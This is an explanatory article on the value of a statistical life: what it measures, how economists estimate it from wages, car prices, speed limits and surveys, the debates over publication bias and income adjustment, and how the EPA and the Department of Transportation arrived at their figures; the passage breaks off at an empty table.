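# The value of a statistical life as a spending threshold: how government safety regulators use it, and whether it applies to large private technology projects

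## What is the value of a statistical life, and how does it become a spending threshold?

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total that a large group of people would pay for small cuts in each member's risk of death that together prevent one expected death. US government agencies use it to put a dollar value on the deaths that a safety or pollution rule is expected to prevent, so that they can compare that value with the rule's cost. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This figure also works as a spending threshold, because a measure that costs much more than $14.2 million for each death it prevents will usually fail the comparison. Whether the VSL should also govern what a private company spends to protect outsiders from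 its own project is less settled, and depends partly on what the VSL measures.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paper *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the value of a statistical life (VSL) with an example of 100,000 people. If each person's risk of dying over the next year fell by 1 in 100,000, the group would have one fewer death on average, though nobody could say whose. The most a person would give up for a stated reduction in risk is their willingness to pay. If that averages $100 for this reduction, the group as a whole would pay $100 × 100,000, or $10 million, which is the VSL. The $10 million is the sum of what people would pay for very small reductions in their own risk, rather than a price that any one of them has set.

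The Department of Transportation's figure values a one-in-a-million reduction in one person's risk of death at $14.20. The EPA once proposed stating its values this way, per "micro-risk", because the phrase "value of a statistical life" suggests that officials are pricing individuals. Other economists have also wanted to drop the phrase, but Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* notes that no new name has replaced it.

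The EPA says the VSL does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. *Life and Death Choices*, a textbook treatment of the subject, shows why with two examples. In the first, a robber with a gun meets someone carrying $1,000, who hands it over and so reveals that staying alive is worth at least $1,000. In the second, a wealthy benefactor offers $10 billion in exchange for the same person's life. Most people would refuse, so the same life now seems to be worth more than $10 billion. The robber's victim can pay no more than the money available, but no such limit applies to the sum a person might demand. Economists use the term willingness to accept for the least a person would take as payment for bearing a stated increase in risk. Both examples involve certain death, for which the amount a person would pay and the amount they would accept can differ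 by any amount. In standard theory, the two are nearly equal for very small changes in risk, and a single rate makes sense only for such changes.

The VSL is also the wrong measure of compensation after a death. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* notes that courts seeking to compensate a family for its financial loss usually count lost earnings and medical costs. That sum leaves out the loss to the person who died. The VSL values the risk of death beforehand, from the perspective of the people who face it.

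### A rate of exchange between money and risk

The EPA's example takes the $100 as given, but the standard economic model explains where such an amount comes from and why it differs between people. *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt, 2020) sets out the model and traces it to work by Drèze in 1962 and Jones-Lee in 1974.

Take a person with wealth w who has a probability p of dying during the current year. Her utility, the economist's measure of how well off she is, depends on which way things go. If she survives, she has utility u(w). If she dies, she has utility v(w), which covers the part of the year she lived through and whatever she gains from leaving her money to her family or others. Her expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

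(1 − p)u(w) + p v(w)

Now lower her risk of death by a tiny amount, dp. That much probability moves from death to survival, so her expected utility rises by [u(w) − v(w)] × dp. Then take a small sum of money, dw, away from her. Her expected utility falls by [(1 − p)u′(w) + p v′(w)] × dw, where u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar if she lives and v′(w) the utility of one more dollar if she dies. The most she would pay is the sum at which the loss exactly cancels the gain. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing one small change by the other gives dw/dp, which is her VSL:

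VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p)u′(w) + p v′(w)]

The numerator is how much better it is for her to survive the year than to die in it. The denominator is the utility she can expect from one more dollar, which is what she gives up when she spends a dollar on safety. The units of utility cancel, leaving dollars per unit of probability. A full unit is the difference between certain survival and certain death. The VSL is so large because economists state it per full unit, although the people whose choices they study pay only for small reductions in their risk of death.

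Suppose survival is worth 10 million units of utility more to her than death, a dollar is worth one unit to her if she lives and nothing if she dies, and her risk of dying this year is 1 in 1,000. The denominator is then 0.999, and her VSL is just over $10 million. She would pay about $100 to reduce that risk by 1 in 100,000, the same as the average member of the EPA's group.

Under the formula, a VSL also depends on the person's circumstances. More wealth raises it, since a richer person has more to enjoy by surviving and misses each dollar less. A higher risk of death raises it too, because a person loses little by giving up money she will probably not live to spend. Economists call this the "dead-anyway" effect, and it can be large. In one of Hammitt's calculations, a fall in the chance of surviving the year from 99% to 50% raises a VSL of $10 million to as much as $19.8 million. An agency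 that applies one figure to everybody therefore chooses to average over differences that the theory predicts.

This holds for small changes in risk. The formula gives the slope of a curve at one point, and as a person buys more safety, she has less money left and less risk to remove, so she values each further reduction less. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) treats the curve as a straight line over the range where most rules operate. On this assumption, someone who would pay $1,000 to lower her annual risk by 1 in 10,000 would pay $5,000 to lower it by 5 in 10,000. The department drops the assumption once the payment becomes a substantial part of a year's income. Most regulation stays well within that limit, since the EPA says its own rules reduce each person's annual risk by no more than about 1 in 1,000.

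### From lost earnings to willingness to pay

Agencies originally used a different method. When they first applied benefit-cost analysis (a comparison of all of a measure's benefits and costs in dollars) to safety in the 1960s and 1970s, they valued a life saved by what the victim would have earned, according to the Department of Transportation. This older cost-of-death value consists of lost earnings and medical costs, or sometimes a figure taken from court awards. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs*, a 1976 article, reports that almost all evaluations of public health and safety programs still valued the lives themselves, often using lifetime earnings.

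Valuing a life by lost earnings is appealing largely because earnings are easy to look up. But this method gives a retired person or a homemaker a value close to zero, and it ignores how much people want to go on living. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the World Health Organization, makes the same criticism. Willingness to pay can include both the earnings a person hopes to keep and everything else that makes survival worth having.

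The alternative came out of military planning. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf 2013) traces it to the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the US Air Force. In 1949 the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers and recommended filling the sky with cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. They gave the crews' lives no weight. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, replied in 1950 that planners could already value a crewman by the most equipment they would sacrifice to save him. If it cost $10,000 to train a replacement but the Air Force would rather lose $15,000 worth of machines than the man, the training cost undervalued him.

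That was still the commander's valuation, and so were the main estimates by Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot who wrote a dissertation on the subject in 1963 under the economist Thomas Schelling. Carlson used the cost of an escape capsule for the B-58 bomber to estimate that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at a minimum of between $1.17 million and $9 million. He also found that pilots accepted about $2,280 a year in hazard pay for an added risk of death of roughly 2 to 5 in 1,000. Dividing the pay by the risk would have given $491,000 to $983,000 per life, but Banzhaf points out that Carlson did not do this division. Nobody had yet treated the risks pilots chose to take as evidence for the Air Force's choice of how many men to lose.

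Schelling did so in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", which also introduced the term. He set aside the worth of human life as too large a question for an economist and asked what it is worth to lower the probability of death. His answer to "Worth to whom?" was the people who might die. He argued that their preferences should count even when the government pays, and that economists could find those preferences through prices or surveys.

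Banzhaf thinks Schelling finessed the difference between the value of saving a number of lives, which a public agency wants to know, and the value people put on small risks, which economists can measure. The VSL connects the two by dividing a payment for risk by the size of the risk, which gives a value per life. The division is harmless, since $100 from each of 100,000 people is the same sum as $10 million for one expected death. The contestable step comes earlier, when private valuations of private risks are used to judge a public decision. That step rests on a claim about whose preferences ought to count, which data on wages or car prices cannot establish.

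### The threshold

Someone who buys a car with better brakes both pays for the extra safety and benefits from it, so the market can reflect at least some of what that safety is worth to her. But when a power station emits smoke, the neighbours bear the risk, and the station's owner pays nothing for it unless someone intervenes. Harm that falls on people outside a transaction, and so is missing from its price, is called an externality. Regulators supply the missing price by multiplying the number of deaths from the smoke by the VSL.

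The calculation is short. An agency first estimates the expected deaths that a rule would prevent, which means taking the probability of each outcome, multiplying it by the deaths in that outcome and adding up the results. A rule that removes a 1-in-100 chance of an accident killing 500 people prevents five expected deaths, the same number as a rule that stops five separate accidents with one victim each. The agency then multiplies the expected deaths by the VSL, as the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* describes, and adds the other benefits. If total benefits exceed total costs, the rule passes. With D for the expected deaths prevented, B for the other benefits and C for the cost, the test is

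VSL × D + B > C

and moving the terms around gives

(C − B) / D < VSL

The left-hand side is the cost per life saved, which is a measure's net cost (its cost minus its other benefits) divided by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent. A measure's benefits therefore exceed its costs exactly when its cost per life saved is below the VSL. Three hypothetical measures illustrate the test with a VSL of $14.2 million.

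| Measure | Cost | Expected deaths prevented | Other benefits counted | Cost per life saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper measure | $60 million | 5 | None | $12 million | Passes |
| Dearer measure | $90 million | 5 | None | $18 million | Fails |
| Dearer measure, with injuries | $90 million | 5 | $25 million | $13 million | Passes |

Preventing five expected deaths is worth $71 million at this VSL. The cheaper measure therefore has a surplus of $11 million, and the more expensive one has a shortfall of $19 million. Counting $25 million of prevented injuries gives the more expensive measure a surplus of $6 million. Every row uses the same VSL, so whether this measure passes depends on which benefits the analyst counts.

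A safety measure can also pass on average even if part of it would fail. Suppose the first $20 million of the cheaper measure prevents four of the five deaths and the remaining $40 million prevents only one. The whole measure still passes at $12 million per life saved, but the last $40 million would fail by itself. Someone deciding how much to spend on safety, and not just whether to approve a finished package, has to apply the threshold to each step and stop when the next one costs more per life saved than the VSL.

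Economists have also looked for a threshold in regulators' past decisions. Resources for the Future's *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* examined EPA decisions for a cost per life saved above which the agency had been reluctant to regulate. Such a threshold reflects officials' past behavior, while the VSL is meant to reflect what the people at risk would pay to reduce that risk, so the two can differ.

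A rule passes the test if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off. Nobody has to pay the compensation, and the EPA acknowledges that the test does not account for who gains and who loses. The result has limited legal force. Executive Order 12866, a presidential instruction to federal agencies, requires a formal benefit-cost analysis for rules with an economic impact of $100 million or more, to inform officials and the public. Among federal environmental statutes, only the Safe Drinking Water Act explicitly calls for such an analysis, and the Clean Air Act's provisions on air quality standards forbid it.

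## How is the figure estimated?

Economists infer the price of a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death from other things that people trade, because nobody sells such a reduction by itself. Most American estimates of the VSL come from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Others come from the prices of safer cars, the time that drivers save by taking risks, and surveys in which people say what they would pay to reduce a risk. The estimates range from less than $1 million to more than $20 million, and much of the research in this field is about why they differ.

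### Extra pay for dangerous work

In American private industry, about 1 worker in 25,000 dies from an injury at work each year. If a typical job pays $360 a year more than it would without that risk, the VSL is $360 times 25,000, or $9 million.

No payslip lists the $360, and a simple comparison of dangerous and safe jobs would not reveal it. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, a review of more than 60 studies from ten countries, point out that the most attractive jobs also tend to be the best paid, because people want more safety as they grow richer. A wage-risk study therefore uses a regression, a statistical technique that estimates how pay changes with one factor while holding the others fixed. A typical equation is

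ln(wage) = a + b·p + c·q + d·H + e·X + error

Here ln(wage) is the natural logarithm of the hourly wage, p is the annual risk of death in the worker's job, and q is the risk of a nonfatal injury. H stands for the worker's traits, such as schooling, experience and union membership, and X for traits of the job, such as the occupation and the physical effort required. The coefficient b is the proportion by which pay rises for each added unit of fatality risk. *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2022) calculates the VSL by multiplying b by the average hourly wage, the hours worked in a year and the number of workers in the denominator of the fatality rate.

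W. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt University economist who has written much of this literature, worked through an example in a 2013 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the agency that compiles American data on employment. He took 126,225 full-time workers from a 2008 survey and estimated b at 0.0024 for each added death per 100,000 workers. An extra risk of 1 in 100,000 thus raised pay by 0.24%. The average wage was $20.88 an hour, so the premium was about 5 cents an hour, or $100 over a year of 2,000 hours. Across 100,000 workers that comes to $10 million. (Viscusi's own figure, before rounding b, is $9.9 million.)

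When he used the wage itself instead of its logarithm, the same data gave $7.9 million, which changed the estimate by a fifth. Theory does not settle which version is right. His equation also left out nonfatal injuries. Some studies have found that this omission inflates the premium for fatal risk, since jobs with a higher risk of death usually have a higher risk of injury too. But the two risks are so closely related that a regression including both often cannot separate their effects.

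The coefficient b is also an average over workers who have sorted themselves among employers. Firms that can make work safer cheaply do so and pay less, while firms for which safety is expensive offer higher wages instead. The workers who mind danger least take the riskier, higher-paid jobs. The estimate therefore describes small changes in risk around the jobs people already hold, not the pay an office clerk would demand to become a logger. Sorting can also produce very low values in dangerous occupations. Kniesner and Viscusi report a 2021 study by Greenberg and colleagues that estimated US soldiers' VSL at only $500,000 to $900,000, based on how their decisions to reenlist responded to bonuses and the risk of death.

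Early studies had poor data on risk. A common source, from the Society of Actuaries, covered 37 occupations with an average death rate of about 1 in 1,000. It counted deaths from any cause and ranked actors among the most endangered workers. Early figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics relied on voluntary reports from a sample of firms and gave a single rate for each industry. They therefore assigned the same risk to office workers and drivers at construction companies, although later data put their death rates at 0.6 and 21.6 per 100,000 workers, respectively.

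Random errors of this kind make the VSL look too low. If the recorded risk equals the true risk plus a random error, the regression recovers on average only a fraction of the true b:

variance of true risk / (variance of true risk + variance of error)

If the errors vary as much as the true risks do, the estimate is half what it should be.

Since 1992 the BLS has run the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries (CFOI), which aims to count every job-related death and checks each against several sources, such as death certificates and workers' compensation records. Researchers can now calculate separate death rates for 72 industries and 10 occupational groups, and their estimates vary less as a result. Kniesner and Viscusi compare the preferred estimates from American studies, in 2015 dollars. Among studies that used other data, the median is $9.0 million and the middle half of estimates runs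 from $3.4 million to $13.5 million. Among those that used the CFOI, the median is $10.2 million and the middle half runs from $8.3 million to $13.5 million. However, the census covers injuries and provides little information about diseases that appear years after exposure.

### What else separates risky jobs from safe ones

Omitting traits of jobs or workers from the regression can bias the estimate even when the risk data are good. Dangerous jobs are often noisy, hot or exhausting as well, and if the regression omits these drawbacks, it attributes the pay for them to risk. Omitting workers' productivity can hide the premium, because more productive workers can earn more and many of them give up some of that extra pay for a safer job, which makes safe jobs look well paid. Viscusi and Aldy cite simulations in which unobserved productivity biases the premium by about 50%, and others in which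 differences in workers' ability to avoid accidents inflate it as much as fourfold.

One response is to follow the same workers over time, which removes the effect of any trait that stays constant. Kniesner, Viscusi, Woock and Ziliak did this in a 2012 paper, using a survey that tracked American workers from 1993 to 2001. They compared changes in each worker's pay with changes in the job's fatality risk. Most of the evidence for a pay premium for risk came from people who changed jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics article, their estimates clustered between $4 million and $10 million in 2011 dollars.

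A companion study covered only workers who changed jobs. Those who moved to safer jobs gave up about as much pay per unit of risk as those who moved to riskier jobs gained. In experiments, by contrast, people have demanded about seven times as much to accept a risk as they would pay to remove it. If wages showed the same gap, a VSL estimated from them would overstate willingness to pay.

Controlling for unobserved traits can change an estimate a great deal. Lavetti surveyed deckhands in the Bering Sea fisheries, where some jobs carry an annual risk of death near 1 in 1,000. At that level of risk, his estimate fell from $12.6 million to $6.6 million in 2009 dollars after he controlled for unobserved traits of the worker, the employer and the match between them. Aldy's *Birds of a Feather* uses both spouses' jobs instead. People tend to marry partners with similar attitudes to risk, so comparing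 couples in this way can control for attitudes that surveys don't record.

Some critics doubt that dangerous work earns a pay premium, and *Risk without reward* (2023) calls the premium a myth. Earlier critics argued that because the risk data varied mainly by industry, the regressions picked up pay differences between industries that had nothing to do with danger. Viscusi and Aldy answer that many studies still found a premium after controlling for broad industry differences. A much stricter test wasn't possible with the old data, because controlling for every industry separately would have left no variation in risk to study. The CFOI's rates by occupation reduce this problem because they show how risk varies within each industry.

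The premium is not universal. The BLS article reports no evidence of one for Mexican immigrants and smaller premiums for Black workers than for white workers, although Mexican immigrants and Black workers both face higher risks. Someone with few alternatives may take a dangerous job for little extra pay, and the wage then reflects a lack of options as well as a preference about risk. Cramer, Kniesner and Viscusi (2025), in *Employer Monopsony Power Does Not Reduce the Value of a Statistical Life*, tested a related worry, that employers with few competitors for workers push the VSL down. Wages were lower in such labor markets, but the premium for risk was a larger share of the wage, and the VSL was no lower.

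Workers can trade pay for risk sensibly only if they know roughly what the risk is. Kniesner and Viscusi cite a study of chemical workers whose assessments of danger matched the industry's recorded injury rate. They also cite Viscusi's 1979 finding that the VSL hardly changed when he accounted for whether workers thought their jobs hazardous. They argue that not everyone has to be well informed, because wages depend mostly on the workers whom an employer can only just attract. This evidence concerns injuries and general impressions of danger, so it leaves open whether anyone can tell a 1-in-25,000 annual risk of death from a 1-in-50,000 one.

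### Cars, seat belts and speed limits

People also trade time and money for safety outside work. Suppose a driver makes 1,000 trips a year, takes six seconds to buckle her seat belt on each and values her time at $18 an hour. Buckling up takes $30 worth of her time a year. If it lowers her annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000, choosing to buckle up implies a VSL of at least $3 million, and choosing not to implies a VSL below that. The estimate depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions about the value of time, the discomfort of the belt and the force of habit.

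Economists compare used-car prices with the safety records of different models, much as they compare wages with death rates at work. As in the wage studies, the effect of safety is hard to isolate, because a safer car may also be newer, larger or more comfortable. Air bags allowed a cleaner test because they made cars safer without changing everything else about them. Rohlfs and colleagues (2015) compared the effect of air bags on car prices with the deaths they prevent. Kniesner and Viscusi give the resulting VSL as $10.5 million in 2015 dollars, close to the estimates from wage studies.

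Another natural experiment gave a much lower number. In 1987 the federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, found that in states that raised the limit, speeds rose by about 2.5 miles per hour and fatality rates by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third. Since these states accepted the additional deaths in return for the time saved, they must have valued preventing each death at no more than this amount.

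That reasoning assumes the states knew how many people the higher limit would kill. A legislature that underestimated the deaths would appear to put a low value on life. The study's design is stronger than most wage regressions because a change in federal policy set off the change in risk. But because the study measures a government's choice, like the Air Force's choice of escape capsules, it is weaker evidence of what drivers themselves would pay.

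Estimates from spending on medical care have also produced a low figure. Economists linked survey answers from Americans over 66 to federal records of their care and estimated a mean VSL of about $1 million at age 67. The values were higher for people who were healthier or richer.

### Asking people directly

A stated-preference study can cover any risk and any group, including retired people, whose valuations of risk can't be inferred from wages. In the most common form, contingent valuation, an interviewer describes a reduction in risk and asks what the respondent would pay for it. In a choice experiment, the respondent picks between options that differ in both cost and risk.

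The main difficulty with surveys is that people struggle with tiny probabilities. Someone who would pay $100 to cut her risk by 1 in 10,000 should pay about $10 to cut it by 1 in 100,000. If she answers $100 to both questions, the first answer implies a VSL of $1 million and the second a VSL of $10 million, so the estimate depends on which question the researcher asks. Careful surveys therefore state the starting risk clearly, illustrate it with visual aids, and include a scope test, which checks whether people will pay more for a larger reduction.

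The best overview of such surveys is *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. It is the largest meta-analysis of the VSL to date, statistically pooling more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. One chapter, *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, compares the methods. In its simplest model, choice experiments give about the same values as wage studies, while contingent valuation gives values about $2.5 million lower. The OECD used three quality criteria, which for surveys are a clear starting risk, visual aids and a scope test. Studies that met all three gave values about $2.2 million higher than studies that met none. The OECD could not explain this difference, which has a wide margin of error.

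Repeating a survey shows how stable its answers are. Alberini and Ščasný asked identical questions about cancer risks in 2014 and 2019, and found that the VSL had risen by 41%. They attributed the rise to higher incomes and a change in how much people dreaded cancer. The OECD chapter *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* describes a survey in China that Hammitt and colleagues repeated after 11 years, when the VSL had grown 25-fold. Income growth could explain this only if the VSL rose by 3% for every 1% rise in income, which is far more than most studies find.

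### Results that never appear in print

The average of published VSL estimates will be too high if unusually low results tend to go unpublished while equally mistaken high ones are published. This could happen because a regression that yields a negative VSL looks like a mistake, so a researcher may not publish it, whereas a result of $10 million is similar to others in the literature.

The usual correction relies on the fact that imprecise studies should err about equally in both directions. If the less precise estimates are also higher on average, some low ones are probably missing. In its simplest form, the analyst fits a line

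published VSL = a + b × standard error

where the standard error measures how imprecise each estimate is. The intercept a is the VSL that a perfectly precise study would report, and the analyst takes it as the corrected value.

Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012) concluded that selective publication had inflated wage-based estimates, and that correcting for this should lower the VSL by 70–80%, to about $1.1 million. Masterman and Viscusi later found that a similar correction would cut the average from stated-preference studies by 90%. If agencies adopted reductions of this size, many safety rules would no longer pass a benefit-cost test.

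Viscusi replied that the CFOI studies hold up better. In 2015 he found that correcting for publication bias lowered their average VSL from $14.0 million to $9.6 million in 2013 dollars, and that the evidence of bias was not statistically significant. His later work showed that the corrected figure depends heavily on which estimates the analyst includes, since a typical article reports many from slightly different regressions. The corrected VSL was $11.4 million in 2015 dollars with all the estimates from CFOI studies, but $4.4 million with only the preferred estimate from each article.

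Kniesner and Viscusi trust the full set of estimates more, because authors may prefer whichever figure agrees best with earlier work. That is reasonable, but authors also decide which regressions to report at all. The literature is also narrow, because Viscusi wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 16 CFOI studies he listed in 2013. The bias appears to be worse outside the United States. Viscusi thinks foreign researchers have treated the high American figures as the norm and reported results to match (*Pricing Lives*, 2018).

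The OECD did not correct for publication bias because it saw problems with the standard method. The method assumes that an estimate's size is unrelated to its standard error. It can also make the effects of survey design look like selective publication, because many surveys rule out negative answers from the start. The OECD instead tried to limit the bias by including working papers, theses and negative estimates.

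### Applying an estimate to other people and other deaths

The VSL from one group of people seldom fits another group exactly. Using it anyway, with or without adjustment, is benefit transfer, and the most common adjustment is for income. The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is η, then

VSL of second group = VSL of first group × (income of second group / income of first group)^η

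Small differences in the elasticity η matter when incomes differ a lot. If the second group is twice as rich as the first, a VSL of $10 million for the first group becomes $14.1 million for the second when η is 0.5, $20 million when η is 1 and $27.1 million when η is 1.44.

All three values have some support. Viscusi and Aldy compared studies from different countries and found an elasticity of about 0.5 to 0.6. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak compared American workers at different wage levels in 2010 and found an average of 1.44. Later work that corrected for selective publication found 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just over 1 elsewhere. The OECD recommends 1, with sensitivity checks at 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones. Viscusi used an elasticity of 1 to convert an American VSL of $10 million into an Australian one of $7.9 million, more than double the Australian government's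 recommended figure at the time. These estimates don't settle the ethical question of whether an agency should value richer people's safety more highly within one country.

Regulators also apply values estimated from deaths at work to other kinds of death. Road deaths seem similar to deaths at work, since both usually involve sudden injuries and many workers die in vehicles. Viscusi and Gentry (2015) separated job-related deaths in vehicles from other deaths at work and found similar VSLs for the two. The OECD also found no significant difference between transport risks and job risks, though its margins of error for most types of risk are several million dollars. However, Kochi and Taylor (2011) studied people who drive for a living and found extra pay for the risk of homicide but none for the risk of accidents, which is the risk that road-safety rules reduce.

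Cancer deaths are harder to value because they often follow long illness and treatment, which wage studies capture only a little. Gentry and Viscusi (2016) split the VSL for fatal injuries into the loss of life and the suffering before it, and estimated that the suffering made up 6% to 25% of the total, depending on the injury. In the OECD's data, studies that mention cancer give significantly higher values. The OECD still advises against a standard cancer premium because cancers vary widely in symptoms and duration, and recommends that analysts value the illness separately.

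### The value of a year

Some measures extend life only briefly. A cancer drug that gives patients a few more months does not prevent a death in the same sense as a guardrail, and analysts often value such gains with the value of a statistical life year (VSLY). The simplest method treats the VSL as the total value of all the years a person can expect to live, with later years discounted at an interest rate r. For someone with L years left,

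VSLY = r × VSL / [1 − (1 + r)^−L]

With a VSL of $10 million, 40 years left and a discount rate of 3%, each year is worth about $433,000. Without discounting, each year is worth $250,000, and at 10% it is worth about $1.02 million. A higher rate makes distant years count for less, so the value per year must be higher to reach the same total. Some studies have found that workers and buyers of used cars discount future years of life at around 10%, while government analysts often use 3%.

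Kniesner and Viscusi put earlier estimates of the value of a statistical life year mostly between $400,000 and $500,000 in 2015 dollars, at a 3% discount rate. A new paper by Viscusi, summarized in Solum (2026), *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, gives $600,000 to $800,000 at the same discount rate, using death rates by industry and occupation. Inflation since 2015 may account for part of the increase. Death rates that also allow for workers' ages give somewhat lower values. Viscusi also used a new method that estimates the value of a year directly from the labor market, which gave higher results than the formula above.

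### How wide is the range?

The most recent broad estimate for the United States comes from the OECD. It draws on 38 American studies from 2009 onward, a mix of wage, consumer and survey research, which gave an average of $7.2 million, with a 95% confidence interval of $5.4 million to $8.9 million. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* raises the average to $8.5 million to match current American incomes. The same adjustment would change the interval to about $6.4 million to $10.5 million.

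The table converts this and other American results to 2022 dollars with the consumer price index.

| Evidence | As reported | In 2022 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| State speed limits (upper bound) | $1.54 million (1997 dollars) | $2.8 million |
| CFOI wage studies, preferred estimates, corrected for selective publication | $4.4 million (2015 dollars) | $5.4 million |
| Workers followed over time | $4 million to $10 million (2011 dollars) | $5.2 million to $13 million |
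| OECD recommendation for the United States | $8.5 million (2022 dollars) | $8.5 million |
| Car prices and air bags | $10.5 million (2015 dollars) | $13 million |
| CFOI wage studies, all estimates, corrected for selective publication | $11.4 million (2015 dollars) | $14.1 million |

Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026), in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life*, argue that taking the median of such divergent studies creates an illusion of consensus. They have a point, since two of the rows differ by a factor of more than two despite using the same body of wage studies. But the rows do not deserve equal weight, because the speed-limit figure depends on what state governments knew and wanted, and the low values for soldiers come from people who had already chosen a dangerous career.

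The better studies support a value of a statistical life (VSL) of roughly $5 million to $14 million in 2022 dollars for the average American. The Department of Transportation's 2025 figure of $14.2 million is about $13 million in 2022 dollars, near the top of that range.

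## How did the EPA and the Department of Transportation arrive at their figures?

### A dispute over chemical labels

American regulators began to adopt the VSL after a 1982 dispute over labels on workplace chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted employers to tell workers which substances were hazardous. The Reagan administration, which had come into office promising to cut regulation, froze an earlier version of the proposal in 1981, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Thorne Auchter Administration, 1981-1984*. Executive Order 12291, issued that year, required agencies to regulate only when the benefits outweighed the costs. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, checked their analyses, and a task force under Vice President George Bush supervised the process.

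OSHA's officials considered the lives the rule would save too sacred to price, so they used the older cost-of-death value instead. On that basis the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and OMB rejected it. OSHA appealed to Bush. Viscusi then prepared an analysis to settle the dispute, with the approval of OMB and the Secretary of Labor. He found many of OMB's criticisms of OSHA's work convincing. But even on OMB's assumptions, the benefits exceeded the costs once he valued the lives at his VSL of $3 million (about $10 million in 2025 dollars), roughly ten times the cost-of-death value. The administration approved the rule, its most ambitious up to that point.

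OSHA had refused to put a price on lives, but in effect it valued them at about a tenth of what workers' own choices implied. OSHA and other agencies soon began to use the VSL, which had a better rationale than lost earnings and made their rules much easier to justify.

The EPA's early figures were rough. Its first economic guidance, in 1983, gave a range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars. Its 1984 analysis of standards for airborne particles used a central value of about $2.8 million in 1985 dollars, taken from six wage-risk studies. But the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988) quotes an EPA official who told a 1985 congressional hearing on asbestos that the agency's $1 million per life was "in essence an arbitrary figure".

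### From $2.5 million to $14.2 million

The Department of Transportation sets one VSL for all its branches, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. The department's first figure, in January 1993, was $2.5 million. Trottenberg and Rivkin's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2011), a memorandum with earlier guidance attached, traces that figure mainly to a survey of 65 studies by the economist Ted Miller. Miller excluded 18 as unsound, tried to correct another 15 for bias, and arrived at $2.2 million in 1988 dollars.

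For the next 15 years the department adjusted its figure only for inflation, which brought it to $3.0 million in 2002. Its officials later found that this method had kept the figure too low, because it used a price index for the whole economy instead of consumer prices and made no allowance for rising incomes. By then OMB was using $5 million whenever an agency supplied no value, and the Department of Labor had recently used $6.8 million. In February 2008 the Department of Transportation replaced its figure, which its officials called "seriously out of date," with $5.8 million. The new figure drew on five studies, four of which pooled the results of many earlier ones.

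*Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2013) set out the Department of Transportation's current method. The department had lost confidence in pooled studies because many of the wage studies they combined used poor data on risk. A panel of five economists, including Viscusi, unanimously advised it to rely only on sound wage studies from the previous ten years that used the CFOI, the government's census of deaths at work. The department found 15 studies that used the census and kept nine. Their estimates ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars, with a simple average of $9.14 million, which the department rounded to $9.1 million.

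Three of the six rejected studies gave no value for workers in general. Another measured risk by occupation alone, which the department considered less accurate than measuring it by industry. The department dropped the remaining two, at $21.7 million and $36.2 million, as implausibly high. If it had kept them, the average would have been $12.7 million. Discarding a study because of its result is hard to defend as a general practice, although Viscusi, who wrote the $21.7 million study, had acknowledged that its estimates were very high.

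Viscusi also wrote or co-wrote six of the nine studies that the department kept, an awkward position for a member of the panel. His studies did not inflate the result, since they average $8.6 million and the other three average $10.2 million.

Each year the department carries the figure forward for inflation and growth in real income. In symbols, its method is

VSL in year t = $9.1 million × (P in year t / P in 2012) × (E in year t / E in 2012)^η

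where P is the consumer price index, E is median weekly earnings after inflation, and η is the income elasticity of the VSL. Before 2013 the department set η at 0.55. Newer American research suggested values of about 1.3 to 1.6, but it compared richer workers with poorer ones at a given time. The officials doubted that such a comparison could show how the VSL changes as a whole population grows richer, and they chose 1 as a compromise.

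When η is 1, the VSL rises in proportion to the median worker's weekly pay in current dollars. Consumer prices rose by about 40% between 2012 and 2025, which raises the VSL from $9.1 million to about $12.8 million. Real earnings grew by about 11%, which raises it to $14.2 million. The Department of Transportation's figure has risen unevenly. It rose by 6% in 2020 alone, from $10.9 million to $11.6 million, probably because layoffs during the pandemic fell mostly on low-paid workers and so raised the median pay of those who still had jobs.

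The table converts the department's figures to 2025 dollars with the consumer price index.

| Year | VSL at the time | In 2025 dollars | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
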